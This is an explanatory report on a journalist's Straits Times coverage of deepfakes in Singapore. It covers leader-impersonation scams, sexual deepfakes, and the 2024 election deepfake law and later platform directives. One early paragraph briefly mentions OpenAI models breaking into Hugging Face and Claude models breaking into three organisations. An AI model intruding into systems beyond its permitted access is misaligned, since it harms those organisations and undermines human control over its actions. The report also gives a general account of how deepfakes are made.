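# Osmond Chia's Straits Times reporting on deepfakes in Singapore

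## Osmond Chia and his articles on deepfakes

Osmond Chia is a BBC News journalist who previously covered technology for The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily. Between December 2023 and December 2024, he wrote a series of articles for the paper on deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Singapore had to hold a general election by November 2025, and scammers were already using fake videos of its leaders to sell bogus investments. Chia covered these scams, the election rules the government was considering, sexual deepfakes, and the software and volunteers meant to catch fakes.

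His BBC work ranges much more widely. *Osmond Chia*, a profile compiled from public sources, lists BBC News stories from the summer of 2026 on the life sentence of the property tycoon who founded Evergrande, US tariffs on a chip material, the opening weekend of a Spider-Man film and a share sale by the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix. He often covers AI, including the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a White House adviser's accusation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had stolen capabilities from an Anthropic model. None of the listed stories is about deepfakes.

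Chia moved from The Straits Times to the BBC at some point between December 2024, when his last known Straits Times article in this run appeared, and June 2026, the date of the earliest credible BBC entry on the profile. The profile also has an entry dated July 2025, on Anthropic's Claude models breaking into three organisations, but the year is almost certainly a mistake because Anthropic disclosed those break-ins in July 2026.

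Catchick Moses, an Armenian businessman, founded The Straits Times in 1845. According to Lingua Sinica's *Unsuspecting Singapore*, it has the largest circulation in Singapore and is considered a newspaper of record. Since a restructuring in 2021, its owner has been SPH Media Trust, usually called SPH Media. The Reuters Institute, in *Soon Kiat Ng*, describes the change as a transition to a company limited by guarantee, a legal form without shareholders. The government helps fund SPH Media, and said in 2022 that it would give the company up to S$180 million a year for five years. Singapore also ranks poorly for press freedom, as Lingua Sinica points out. This context is relevant to one of Chia's articles, in which the only interviewee is a government minister.

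### The five articles

Chia's known Straits Times articles on the subject are these:

- 30 December 2023: *Public urged to be on guard as deepfake content will grow more sophisticated*, on fake videos of Singapore's leaders and how to spot them.
- 10 July 2024: *Temporary deepfake ban discussed as way to tackle AI falsehoods during Singapore election*, on how the government might regulate deepfakes before the vote.
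- 4 September 2024: *ST Engineering's deepfake detector among tools to battle AI-generated misinformation*, on a detection product for banks, media companies and other businesses.
- 15 September 2024: *Social workers in S'pore raise concerns over deepfake porn*, on services that turn a photo of someone's face into a nude image.
- 8 December 2024: *Fact-checkers enlisting AI to detect fake news ahead of GE2025*, on CheckMate, a free fact-checking service that people reach through WhatsApp.

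The list may be incomplete. The last article is only loosely related to deepfakes, since it covers fake news in general and the AI it describes is mostly used by fact-checkers. The newspaper edition carried the article on sexual deepfakes under another headline, *Easy access to deepfake porn services raises alarm*, so a reader could easily count it twice.

Other reporters wrote some of the paper's best-known reports on deepfakes from these months. Chin Soo Fang wrote the main coverage of the 2024 bill against deepfakes of election candidates. She reported analysts' views of it in *Bill to combat deepfakes during election timely despite challenges*, its introduction in *Bill to combat digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections tabled in Parliament*, and the vote in *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections*. Kyleen Cabael covered the blackmail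 of men with fake nude pictures in *Scammers using deepfake nude images to demand money from victims in Singapore* (June 2024), and Chia only mentions those cases again in his September article. It is not established who wrote The Straits Times' *Deepfake video of DPM Wong promoting investment scam circulating online* (2023). It came out two days before Chia's first article and covers some of the same material, so it could easily be credited to him by mistake.

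### How a deepfake is made

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user used open-source face-swapping software to make pornography with people's faces without their consent (Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, 2026). People now use the word for faked voices and still pictures too. In *Deepfakes and the Crisis of Credibility*, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, classes deepfakes as synthetic media, the wider term for any video, audio or image that AI has generated or altered, whether or not it deceives anybody.

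In December 2023, Chia explained the basics of how deepfakes are made. AI software can learn a person's facial expressions and way of speaking from a library of footage. Online generators open to the public can then match the face to a voice in any language. His example was the pop star Taylor Swift speaking fluent Mandarin.

A forger usually has to fake both the voice and the face. Voice-cloning software turns a recorded sample into a numerical description of how the speaker sounds, then generates new speech in that voice from whatever script the forger types in. The sample can be very short; GovTech's *AI scams are everywhere, so here's how you can outsmart them* puts it at three seconds of audio. Lip-syncing software goes through real footage frame by frame, predicts the shape the mouth should make at each moment of the new soundtrack, and redraws the mouth to fit. The eyes, the clothes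 and the room can all stay as the camera recorded them, which is a large part of why the result convinces people.

The fake video of Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, fits this description closely. The forgers used genuine Straits Times footage of Wong at a doorstop interview, a short exchange with waiting reporters. They added a voice that mimicked his pitch and intonation, and changed his mouth to match. The newspaper's logo appeared in the top right-hand corner, and SPH Media had to tell people that neither it nor the paper had made the video. Viewers could still see that the mouth looked wrong. The experts in Chia's first article told readers to watch the lips because that is the part the software redraws in this kind of video.

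By 2024, forgers could make some kinds of fake from a private person's profile photo, without the hours of video available of a prime minister. In the same December article, Chia described Dirfa (Diverse yet Realistic Facial Animations), a research program from a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore that animates a face from a single photo and an audio recording. The team means it for virtual assistants and similar apps, and watermarks everything the program produces. The nude-image services in Chia's September 2024 article also needed just one picture, as long as the face was clearly visible, and joined it to a computer-rendered body within seconds.

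### The two laws in the background

Singapore had passed two broad laws that could reach a deepfake by the time Chia began writing about them. Neither is specifically about deepfakes.

The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), which dates from 2019, deals with false statements of fact. If a minister finds that such a statement is circulating in Singapore and thinks acting is in the public interest, the minister can order whoever posted it to publish a correction or stop sharing it. After a correction order, the original post can stay up with a notice attached. These duties apply only once a minister gives an order, but Chia's first summary, that the law "requires offenders to insert a correction notice", could leave a reader thinking the duty is automatic. His wording in July 2024, that the authorities may order a correction or an end to the sharing, is closer to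 the law. That month Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, told an audience that included Chia that AI does not change how the law applies, saying "It doesn't matter how the fake news was generated".

The Online Criminal Harms Act, which came into force in stages from 2024, targets crime rather than falsehood. It lets the authorities order individuals, companies and internet service providers to remove or block access to criminal content, and Chia wrote that it covers deepfakes used in malicious campaigns. The authorities can also order platforms to act against scams. TSMP Law's *Tania Chin interviewed on CNA* (2024) summarises a lawyer's view that the government can also use the Act against deepfake pornography on an online platform.

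A fake investment video falls under both laws because it is false and part of a fraud. But someone who makes a nude picture of a classmate and openly calls it a fake has arguably made no false statement for a minister to correct, so POFMA is of little use to the classmate. The picture may still count as criminal content under the newer Act. POFMA also seems poorly suited to anonymous scammers, who have no reason to publish a correction. Ministers can also send orders to the platforms, which helps, but only after someone has found the video.

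### Whose word the articles rest on

These are news reports, so they consist mostly of other people's claims, and the sourcing varies a good deal between articles.

The article on sexual deepfakes is the best supported. The newspaper did its own search and found more than six Telegram channels offering "nude renders" of real people, with up to 95,000 subscribers. Any reader with the app could have checked this. Chia also quoted a counsellor at an addiction recovery centre, staff from three organisations that teach online safety or help victims of online harm, and specialists from two security companies, Check Point and Trend Micro. He reported near the top of the article that the social workers had not yet met a victim of deepfake harassment in Singapore. The article is therefore good evidence that the services existed and that anyone could reach them, but much weaker evidence of how many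 people in Singapore they had hurt.

For the December 2023 article, Chia relied on politicians' warnings to the public, a Google spokesman and two experts. The experts were Lu Shijian, the academic whose team built Dirfa, and Dimitry Fisher, a senior vice-president at Aicadium, a software company that works with the authorities on AI standards through the AI Verify Foundation. Both clearly know the technology, but neither gave figures on how often people fall for fakes or how well their own tips work. Google said it had taken down a scam advert that ran on YouTube. Chia also reported that Google did not say whether anyone had vetted the advert beforehand.

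The only interviewee in the July 2024 article is Teo, who spoke in a 25-minute onstage conversation at a Reuters conference. Chia added some figures on deepfakes from South Korea, and about a third of the piece is on data centres and Singapore's wider AI plans. He quoted no opposition politician, lawyer or technology company. As the minister in charge, Teo is one of the best sources on the government's thinking, but the article doesn't cover whether an election ban would work or who might object to one.

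The two articles on tools open with accounts from people who had something to promote. Tan Boon Leong, head of data science and AI at the engineering group ST Engineering, had worked on the detector he described to Chia, which the company had launched the day before the article appeared. Tan Bing Wen, who founded CheckMate, was appealing for more volunteers when he spoke to Chia. Both men were well placed to explain what their tools are supposed to do, but the opening paragraphs give no error rate for either tool.

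Chia seldom passes judgement himself. The clearest exception is a line from December 2023, "The authorities globally are playing catch-up", which he attributes to nobody. His examples were the European Union's AI Act and Singapore's two laws. POFMA is a slightly odd example because it had been in force for four years by then, but the line is fairly accurate if it means that lawmakers had not yet written rules with deepfakes in mind. Teo partly agreed six months later, when she said of deepfakes in elections that the law "may not be specific enough" in some areas. In the same passage, Chia incorrectly wrote that the EU had passed the AI Act that December. Negotiators had only reached a deal on it, and the European Parliament did not approve it until March 2024.

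Chia's July article also makes a judgement that is easy to miss because it looks like plain reporting. He opened by writing that Singapore was "even discussing a temporary ban", and the same idea is in the headline. In the remarks he quotes, Teo mentioned South Korea's 90-day ban but said it "can't quite apply in our context", because Singapore's election period is so short and nobody knows the date 90 days ahead. She did say that the government would have to find something suitable, so "discussing" is a fair, if generous, description.

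Most of the gloomier statements in the articles come from people other than Chia. Lu said that deepfakes would become harder to spot. A group of experts who met in Singapore in December 2023 warned that people may soon be unable to tell a human source from a bot. David Sancho, a threat researcher at Trend Micro, told Chia what tends to happen when the authorities shut down a channel for fake nudes: "if you close one platform, another pops up."

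## Deepfakes in scams, blackmail and sexual abuse

A fake video of a prime minister selling investments does little harm unless viewers believe it. But a fake nude picture of a real woman can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, because the harm comes from using her likeness without her consent. Warnings and labels can stop a scam, but they are little comfort to the woman, who mostly wants the picture removed.

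Chia's December 2023 article is mainly about deception, and his September 2024 article is mainly about the misuse of people's likenesses. Blackmail with fake nudes has elements of both.

### The fake videos of December 2023

Chia reported that scammers had used fakes of three public figures to promote investments: Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister; his deputy, Lawrence Wong; and Lee's wife, Ho Ching, a former chief executive of the state investment company Temasek. On 29 December, the day before the article came out, Lee warned the public on Facebook not to respond to videos of him offering investments or giveaways. In the fake, he seemed to recommend a cryptocurrency scheme during an interview with the Beijing-based broadcaster CGTN, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Singapore PM Lee warns that video of him promoting investment scam*. Nobody knew who was behind it.

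On 11 December, Wong also warned of posts claiming that the authorities were planning a "circuit breaker", Singapore's name for its 2020 lockdown, because Covid-19 cases were rising. Chia calls these "deepfake posts" but doesn't describe them or say how AI was involved. POFMA fits this case much better than it fits the investment videos, because the posts made a false claim about government policy and a correction notice would have given readers the information they needed.

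The fake of Ho ran as an advert on YouTube, before the videos people had chosen to watch. Google, which runs YouTube, told Chia that it had taken down the advert and terminated the channel behind it. Google did not say whether anyone had vetted the advert, which matters because a platform can check an advert before showing it.

Google's spokesman also promised that YouTube would soon require creators to disclose realistic videos that they had made or altered with AI. Viewers would see a notice in the description panel, and on the video itself if the subject was sensitive, such as an election, a conflict or a health crisis. This probably would not have stopped the Ho advert, since scammers have no reason to disclose that their videos are fake. The EU's AI Act, which Chia cited as a model, has a similar weakness, because the deal that negotiators had reached that month would rely on people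 who make AI videos to watermark them.

Lu Shijian, the Nanyang Technological University academic, told Chia that the authorities and the platforms must do more to penalise people who create and spread malicious deepfakes, and that the public needed to learn to spot and report them. But penalties only work if someone can find the culprit, and nobody had identified who made the Lee video or uploaded the Ho advert.

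### More videos, and the orders to Meta

The scams continued after Lee stepped down as prime minister in May 2024. On 2 June he warned of another video, which promised guaranteed investment returns. The Straits Times reported that the scammers had taken real footage of his 2023 National Day message, dubbed it with an imitation of his voice and altered his mouth movements to match. Lee called this "extremely worrying". Wong, his successor, issued a similar warning in March 2025. Bloomberg's *Deepfakes of Singapore PM used to sell crypto and permanent residency programme* (2025) describes fake videos of Wong selling cryptocurrency, money-making schemes and help with applications for permanent residency. A prime minister's endorsement probably matters more to people applying for residency than to people buying cryptocurrency.

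By then the government had decided to go beyond warnings. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) reported a rise between June 2024 and June 2025 in Facebook scams that used videos or images of senior politicians. The police disrupted about 2,000 such adverts and accounts in that period. On 24 September 2025 they gave Meta, Facebook's owner, the first directive under the Act. Goh Pei Ming, a junior home affairs minister, had announced it three weeks earlier. In *Global Anti-Scam Summit Singapore* (2025), Goh said the police chose Meta because scammers used Facebook more than any other platform for these impersonations.

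Meta had until 30 September to strengthen its facial recognition and prioritise reports from users in Singapore. If it failed to comply without a reasonable excuse, a court could fine it up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction.

Facial recognition suits this problem quite well. The software compares the face in an advert with stored pictures of the people it protects, so it can flag a suspicious advert without working out whether the footage is real. Scammers can't easily disguise the face, because the scam only works if viewers recognise it. But the software only protects people whose pictures it has.

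The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) reports that fewer Facebook scams used the listed politicians after the first directive, but that scammers switched to people it did not cover. The police issued a second directive on 27 January 2026. It extended the protection to the remaining office holders by 31 January, to people at high risk of impersonation by 28 February, and to notable Facebook users in Singapore by 30 June.

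It is hard to tell how much the first directive achieved, because the ministry gave no figures for the fall. Facebook scams were also dropping because Meta had started checking the government-issued identification of everyone who advertised on Facebook. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* links these checks to a fall of about 38% in Facebook scam cases between July and September 2025, compared with the same months of 2024. Nearly all of that period was before the directive. There is also no public verdict on whether Meta complied. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive* (2025) said the government would assess this once Meta had submitted documents by 31 October, and the police were still reviewing the matter the following February.

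Meta says user reports of scam adverts fell by more than 50% worldwide between June 2024 and October 2025. Biometric Update's *Singapore tells Meta to expand facial recognition* reports this alongside a Reuters investigation, which found that "high risk" scam adverts bring Meta as much as US$7 billion a year. At that rate, Meta would earn enough from these adverts in about an hour to cover Singapore's maximum fine of S$1 million (about US$791,000). In Taiwan, Meta instead faced a possible fine of US$180,000 for each unverified scam advert, and it complied with a law requiring it to verify advertisers. Officials there reported a 96% drop in investment scam adverts.

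On 9 September 2026 Singapore's Parliament raised the country's own maximum fine to S$10 million and the daily fine to S$300,000, as Sun (2026) reports in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*. The new codes of practice that the authorities issued that August may matter more. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), designated online services must now verify that anyone advertising financial services has a licence before publishing the advert. Google would not tell Chia whether it had made this sort of advance check.

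Fake adverts were still getting through that October. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Investment Scams Involving Impersonation Of Popular Investors On Facebook* (2026) described scammers on Facebook posing as well-known investors and financial personalities. Five days later, the force published *Police Advisory On Fake Advertisements Of AI-Generated Police Officers* (2026), about adverts in which AI-generated officers offered to recover money that people had lost to scams. If those officers are invented, the adverts are synthetic media but not deepfakes, and facial recognition has no real person's face to match.

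### The fake Zoom meeting

The costliest known case in Singapore involving a leader's likeness began with a WhatsApp message rather than an advert. The Singapore Police Force disclosed it on 14 May 2026 in its *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The message appeared to come from Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, and told the victim to attend a meeting with the prime minister. An email followed, asking for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. It came with a letter of guarantee bearing Lawrence Wong's signature, promising that the government would repay the money within 15 business days. The scammers also had the victim sign a non-disclosure agreement.

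He then joined the Zoom call, where he saw deepfakes of the prime minister and other officials from Singapore and abroad. The police did not say whether the deepfakes could answer questions or were recordings. After the call, the scammers contacted him on WhatsApp, and he sent at least S$4.9 million to a company's bank account in several transfers. He eventually became suspicious and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

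The video was probably the most convincing part, but the scammers had prepared him well before he saw it. They seemed to target business people who had dealt with government officials and would find such an invitation less strange. The non-disclosure agreement also gave him a reason not to ask anybody for advice. Scammers had already used this approach on companies. In its account of 2025, the Singapore Police Force describes criminals who posed as senior executives with a confidential deal, asked staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement and in some cases used digital manipulation in Zoom meetings.

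None of the measures against Facebook adverts would have stopped this. The police had issued an alert on 6 May, and three days later they charged three people with SIM card offences over earlier cases that used the same method. One of the August codes now covers messaging and video-conferencing services.

*Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) reports that scammers use leaders' faces elsewhere in Southeast Asia too. Lee posted a more unusual warning that July, a video in which he acted out a scam call from himself (*'A call from me?*, AsiaOne, 2026).

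### What the scam figures count

The police publish detailed figures on scams in which someone poses as a government official. These are easy to mistake for figures on deepfakes.

| Period | Official-impersonation cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,504 | S$151.3 million |
| 2025 | 3,363 | S$242.9 million |
| January to June 2025 | 1,772 | S$132.9 million |
| January to June 2026 | 1,363 | S$90.8 million |

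Nearly all of these cases are phone scams. The Singapore Police Force found that in 94.2% of those from the first half of 2026, a caller pretended to be from a bank, telecoms company or financial firm, then passed the victim to a fake local official who accused them of money laundering. The other 5.8% were also phone calls, usually ending with a fake foreign police officer. Those shares add up to 100%, so it is unclear where the police counted the Zoom case. Victims of fake Lee adverts may not be in the table either, because the police count investment scams separately. Those scams cost victims S$169.8 million in the same six months.

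The fall from 1,772 to 1,363 cases in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence about deepfakes or Meta. A rule about Facebook can't have had much effect on phone calls, but a reader could easily connect the two because Sun reports the drop immediately after the police's claim that the directives had reduced impersonation scams on Facebook.

There is no official count of deepfake scams. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Number of Deepfake-Related Scams* (2024), the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the police did not track them and that the number of reports was "not high". In the ministry's *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026), he still could not give a number, and he did not repeat that it was "not high". This time he explained that finding out whether AI made a video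 takes a forensic examination, which many investigations don't need and which may be inconclusive.

That is reasonable as police work, because the victim loses the same money and the police can order a platform to block the scam whether or not AI was involved. But it leaves the public with only individual cases and no way to tell whether deepfake scams are becoming more common.

### Fake nudes and blackmail

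Chia's first article briefly mentioned a case in Spain, where fake images of naked underage girls caused an outcry in September 2023. A year later, he reported on services that anyone in Singapore could use to make such images. Many of the services were free, while administrators of some Telegram channels that the newspaper found made the images for a fee. People use Telegram worldwide, so the figure of up to 95,000 subscribers doesn't show how many customers were in Singapore.

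People had been making fake nudes of celebrities with Photoshop for years, but that took some skill and time. David Sancho, the Trend Micro researcher, told Chia that deepfake software had become more widely available since late 2023 and that any teenager could use it. In South Korea, people were making sexual deepfakes of women and girls from school and social media photos, then sharing them in chatrooms. The social workers in Chia's article feared that the same would happen in Singapore.

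They had not yet met any victims, but Alvin Seng, a counsellor at the addiction recovery centre We Care Community Services, was seeing deepfake pornography become more common among the addicts he treated. Schools had also begun to raise the subject with the centre. "I'd imagine that cases are coming soon," he said.

Singapore already had victims, though, according to Chia's article. In June 2024, fraudsters blackmailed at least four men with deepfakes that used their faces. One man received an explicit video of himself from a stranger, who threatened to circulate it unless he paid $700. The victim knows the video is fake, but the threat works because his family or colleagues might believe it, or because he would be ashamed for them to see it even if they didn't. The social workers were describing the people who had come to them for help, and these men may have gone to the police instead.

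The article's best survey figure comes from a 2023 study by SG Her Empowerment, a non-profit organisation, which found that nearly a tenth of internet users had personally experienced image-based sexual abuse. The figure is difficult to interpret because it covers both deepfakes and real pictures shared without consent, and Chia gives no separate figure for deepfakes.

The people Osmond Chia interviewed disagreed somewhat about what would help. Natalie Chia of SG Her Empowerment wanted the law to ban creating, possessing or sharing image-based sexual abuse material. Ben Chua, who runs the charity Cyber Youth Singapore, said that harassers are usually anonymous and that technology companies can be slow to remove content. Sancho doubted that closing channels achieves much, because new ones replace them. Singapore's history gives his view some support. The Telegram group SG Nasi Lemak, which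 gave more than 44,000 users access to lewd images of girls and revenge pornography, closed in 2019. Five years later, Osmond Chia easily found channels that made new images on request. Still, closing a channel may help the people whose pictures are in it.

Shem Yao of the non-profit Touch Cyber Wellness advised victims to report the material to the police and the platform, and to keep copies of the images with the dates, times and usernames, even if doing so was painful.

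### Help for victims since 2024

Singapore has since done much of what Natalie Chia asked for. Ben Chester Cheong, a law lecturer, describes the changes in The Straits Times' *When a deepfake image becomes real harm* (2026). The Penal Code already covered possessing, sharing or threatening to share an explicit image altered to show a real person. A 2025 amendment added images that AI generates from scratch, and made it an offence to intentionally produce one without the person's consent. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate may therefore be breaking the law before sending it to anyone.

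But a criminal case does not take the picture down, and quick removal matters because people copy and repost it. Cheong cites a 2025 study by Singapore's media regulator, which found that platforms took about five days or more to act on valid reports of online harm. He also cites a 2024 test in which the social network X removed AI-made intimate images within about a day if the complaint was about copyright, but left them up for more than three weeks if it was about non-consensual nudity. X could evidently remove the images quickly, so technical difficulty is a weak excuse for the delay.

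Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025 to deal with these delays. During the debate, which lasted more than eight hours, some MPs worried that the new agency's powers would go too far, according to *Singapore Parliament passes online harms Bill* (Lee, 2025). That agency, the Online Safety Commission, opened on 29 June 2026. Victims of most online harms have to complain to the platform first, but victims of intimate image abuse can go straight to the commission. It can order a platform to remove content, block access to it or restrict an account. *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims* (Lee and Koh, 2026) reports that the commission can also give orders to the administrators of online groups. This power could be useful against channels like the ones Chia found.

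Telegram has also become more cooperative. It used to ignore police requests to disrupt criminal activity, but the Singapore Police Force reported in February 2026 that Telegram had acted on every direction issued under the Online Criminal Harms Act. Platforms generally acted on directions within 24 hours. This is encouraging, but Sancho's objection still applies because the police have to find each new channel.

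The commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months. Sardar (2026), in *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*, lists harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) as the most common complaints. Platforms had resolved more than 90% of the reports that the commission referred to them. That figure may be of little use for judging sexual deepfake cases, since those victims don't have to go through the platform. Some of the commission's cases involve AI and sexual blackmail, according to Zachariah (2026) in *500+ reports in 2 months*, but there is no published count of them.

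Renae Cheng, a 31-year-old content creator, had already spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos that showed a stranger kissing and groping her when the new system began. AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) reports that the man behind the videos also sent her rape and death threats. He is difficult to prosecute because he lives overseas, so an order to the platform may help her more than the new criminal offence.

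The offence also covers only intimate images, but other fakes can be deeply upsetting too. South China Morning Post's *Singaporean man traumatised over ex-schoolmate’s AI photos of them as family* (June 2026) reported on Luke (a pseudonym), whose former schoolmate had posted AI pictures of the two of them dating, expecting a baby and holding a newborn. He had last seen her 15 years earlier and learned of the pictures from a friend. Luke called the discovery "traumatising" and went to the police.

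## Election deepfakes and the law of 2024

When Chia wrote about election deepfakes on 10 July 2024, the government had not yet decided what to do about them. Josephine Teo thought existing law might have gaps and said new rules would need to address them.

His most recent local example was a set of AI-generated videos, unrelated to scams, in which Lee Hsien Loong, by then senior minister, appeared to comment on international affairs and foreign leaders. Lee had warned the public about them on 27 June. The Straits Times (2024) reported that he thought the makers might not be after money but were clearly malicious, because they wanted viewers to believe that he or the government held these views. He called this "dangerous and potentially harmful to our national interests". The law that Parliament passed that October would not have covered these videos, because no election was under way.

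### South Korea's 90-day ban

The South Korean ban that Teo mentioned is broad. Soon and Quek (2024), in *Safeguarding Elections from Threats Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, quote its text, under which nobody may "produce, edit, distribute, screen or post" deepfake videos for campaigning. Lawmakers allowed AI content that encourages people to vote or is used internally by parties. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about S$49,000).

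Chia also reported that the South Korean authorities found 129 deepfakes that broke the ban between 29 January, when it took effect, and 16 February, or nearly seven a day. He gave no source for the count. By October, Teo was citing a total of 388 takedowns. Nobody in these accounts says how many deepfakes the authorities missed.

Her objection to copying it was practical. For Singapore's next election, held on 3 May 2025, a 90-day ban would have had to start on 2 February, more than two months before the government announced the polling date on 15 April.

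Carol Soon and Samantha Quek, researchers at the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, published their paper a month after Chia's article and addressed the possible ban. They advised the government to consider what counts as a deepfake and which ones it would still permit. Those questions became the main subject of the parliamentary debate.

### What Parliament passed

Parliament unanimously passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, or ELIONA, on 15 October 2024. The law is much narrower than the ban in Chia's headline. In her *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024), Teo said the government had considered temporarily banning all political deepfakes during elections but decided this was unnecessary. She saw nothing wrong with a party using AI to improve the background of its campaign material. Her speech supports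 Chia's line about a temporary ban better than the remarks he quoted in July do.

Teo set out four criteria in her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024). The ban applies only to content that meets all of them:

- It is or includes online election advertising, which means online material that people could reasonably regard as intended to help or harm a candidate's or party's chances.
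- Someone has generated or manipulated it digitally.
- It depicts a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

Digital manipulation includes Photoshop, dubbing and splicing, so a forger can break this law without using AI at all.

The ban runs from the Writ of Election, the document that formally starts an election, to the close of polling. Before nominations, prospective candidates are protected only if they pay their election deposit and let the Elections Department publish their names. They can keep their plans secret until Nomination Day, but the law does not cover fakes of them until then.

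A candidate who finds a fake reports it to the Returning Officer, the official who runs the election, and declares that it is false. Officials also check the content with detection software, which may show that someone altered a video. The candidate's declaration is useful because software can't establish what a candidate said at a private dinner. If the complaint holds up, the Returning Officer can order individuals, platforms or internet providers to remove the content or block access to it in Singapore. Teo expected them to respond within hours.

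A social media company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Anyone else faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Publishing or sharing the fake is also an offence, but people have a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was false.

A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration faces a fine of S$2,000 and, once convicted, is barred from standing for election, for three years according to the law firm Rajah & Tann. A winning candidate can also lose the seat, which is probably a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

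### How the definition handles particular cases

MPs tested the bill on specific kinds of content. Teo's answers, from her two speeches, come to this:

| Content | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cartoon or meme mocking a candidate | No, if it is unrealistic | People can tell that the candidate did not really do it |
| A realistic deepfake with a label saying so | Yes | Viewers can miss a label, and others can remove it before reposting |
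| An AI video of a candidate reading a speech that a person wrote | Yes | The video is fake even though the script is not AI-generated |
| A fake celebrity endorsement | No | The celebrity is not a candidate |
| A deepfake in a family chat group | No | The message is private |
| A deepfake that flatters a candidate | Yes | It still deceives voters |

A deadpan parody is harder to judge than the cartoon, because Teo gave two tests that don't quite match. She said memes are generally safe because a reasonable person can tell fact from fiction. But she also said the ban applies as long as some voters reasonably find the content believable, and that no group of deceived voters is too small to matter. A parody that most people laugh at but a few believe could be allowed under the first test and banned under the second.

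The ban on AI speeches may also cover some fairly harmless campaigning. Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the National University of Singapore's AI Institute, told Chin about videos that India's Bharatiya Janata Party made of one of its politicians, Manoj Tiwari, in which he appeared to speak in different dialects without having to record the speech again in each. A Singapore candidate might want to do the same in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil. Yet a realistic video would show the candidate saying something he or she never said, so it seems to meet the definition even if the candidate commissioned it.

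Zhulkarnain Abdul Rahim and Vikram Nair asked why the ban left out fakes of influencers and performers. Teo replied that officials would have to decide how influential a person must be, and that someone obscure could become prominent during the campaign. She preferred to rely on the people depicted to correct the record. Drawing that line is difficult, but these fakes are a significant omission. When Teo later listed fakes that had distorted elections abroad, she included videos of Bollywood stars who appeared to endorse parties in India. A dead person also cannot correct the record, and Soon and Quek describe a deepfake of Suharto, Indonesia's late president, that reached more than 4.7 million views before the country's 2024 election.

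For chat groups, the Returning Officer considers how many people can see the content, whether the group is open to the public and how its members know one another. A large Telegram group that anyone can join would count as public. But a video forwarded between family groups might still reach many voters without appearing in a group that the law covers.

Louis Ng pointed out that a candidate who benefits from a flattering deepfake may have no reason to stop it, as Chin reported. Teo said that rival candidates and members of the public could also ask for a review. The Returning Officer would still ask the candidate in the video for a declaration, but could act without one if other evidence showed that the content was fake.

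### The objections

Singapore's opposition supported the bill, so the debate was about its details. The most persistent questioner was He Ting Ru of the opposition Workers' Party, who had asked that May what candidates could do about a fake released on polling day or on Cooling-off Day, the day before, when campaigning stops. The Prime Minister's Office replied in *Recourse for political candidates affected by deepfake or fake news* (2024) that the Returning Officer could already order the removal of any election advertising published on those two days. The new law also gave candidates a way to get fakes removed earlier in the campaign.

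She and Yip Hon Weng, an MP from the ruling People's Action Party, wanted the ban to last longer. Teo again pointed to the unknown polling date, and said that a code of practice for platforms would deal with fakes at other times. The unknown date is a good argument against a ban that starts a set number of days before the election, like South Korea's, but a ban doesn't have to be tied to a polling date. Soon and Quek note that Brazil's rule has no clear time frame. A year-round ban in Singapore would need a different list of people to protect, since there are no candidates between elections, and sitting MPs would be an obvious place to start.

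Yip also warned that terms such as "realistic but false representations" could lead to overreach and stifle legitimate political expression. According to Chin, Teo replied that disinformation can have violent consequences even if only a small group believes it. That argument supports a broad ban but does little to reassure someone worried about how officials will use one.

Several MPs asked what happens if the Returning Officer takes down genuine content. The person who posted it can send evidence to the Returning Officer and, if that fails, ask a court to review the decision. If the content turns out to be lawful, they can post it again. But campaigning in 2025 lasted only about nine days, and a ruling after the vote would do little to help someone whose genuine video was taken down in the last week.

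Politicians can also dismiss a real recording as a deepfake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". Soon gave Chin an example from Turkey, where real compromising footage of a candidate was said to be fake. Teo answered this concern by pointing to the technical check and the penalties for false declarations. These should deter candidates from lying to the Returning Officer, but anyone can still call a real recording a deepfake at a rally without filing a complaint.

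He Ting Ru opposed letting news outlets reproduce banned fakes in their election coverage, but she also wanted short educational videos, which would probably have to show such fakes. Teo said she was "slightly puzzled" by this. She argued that authorised news agencies have a duty to report accurately, and that the media already reprint scam images as warnings. Teo's argument is stronger, because it is hard to warn people about a video without showing it. But her exemption covers only authorised agencies, so a blogger who reposts a fake to expose it would probably have to argue that the post is not election advertising. Adding a label is not enough, and the defence for careless sharing only helps people who didn't know the content was fake.

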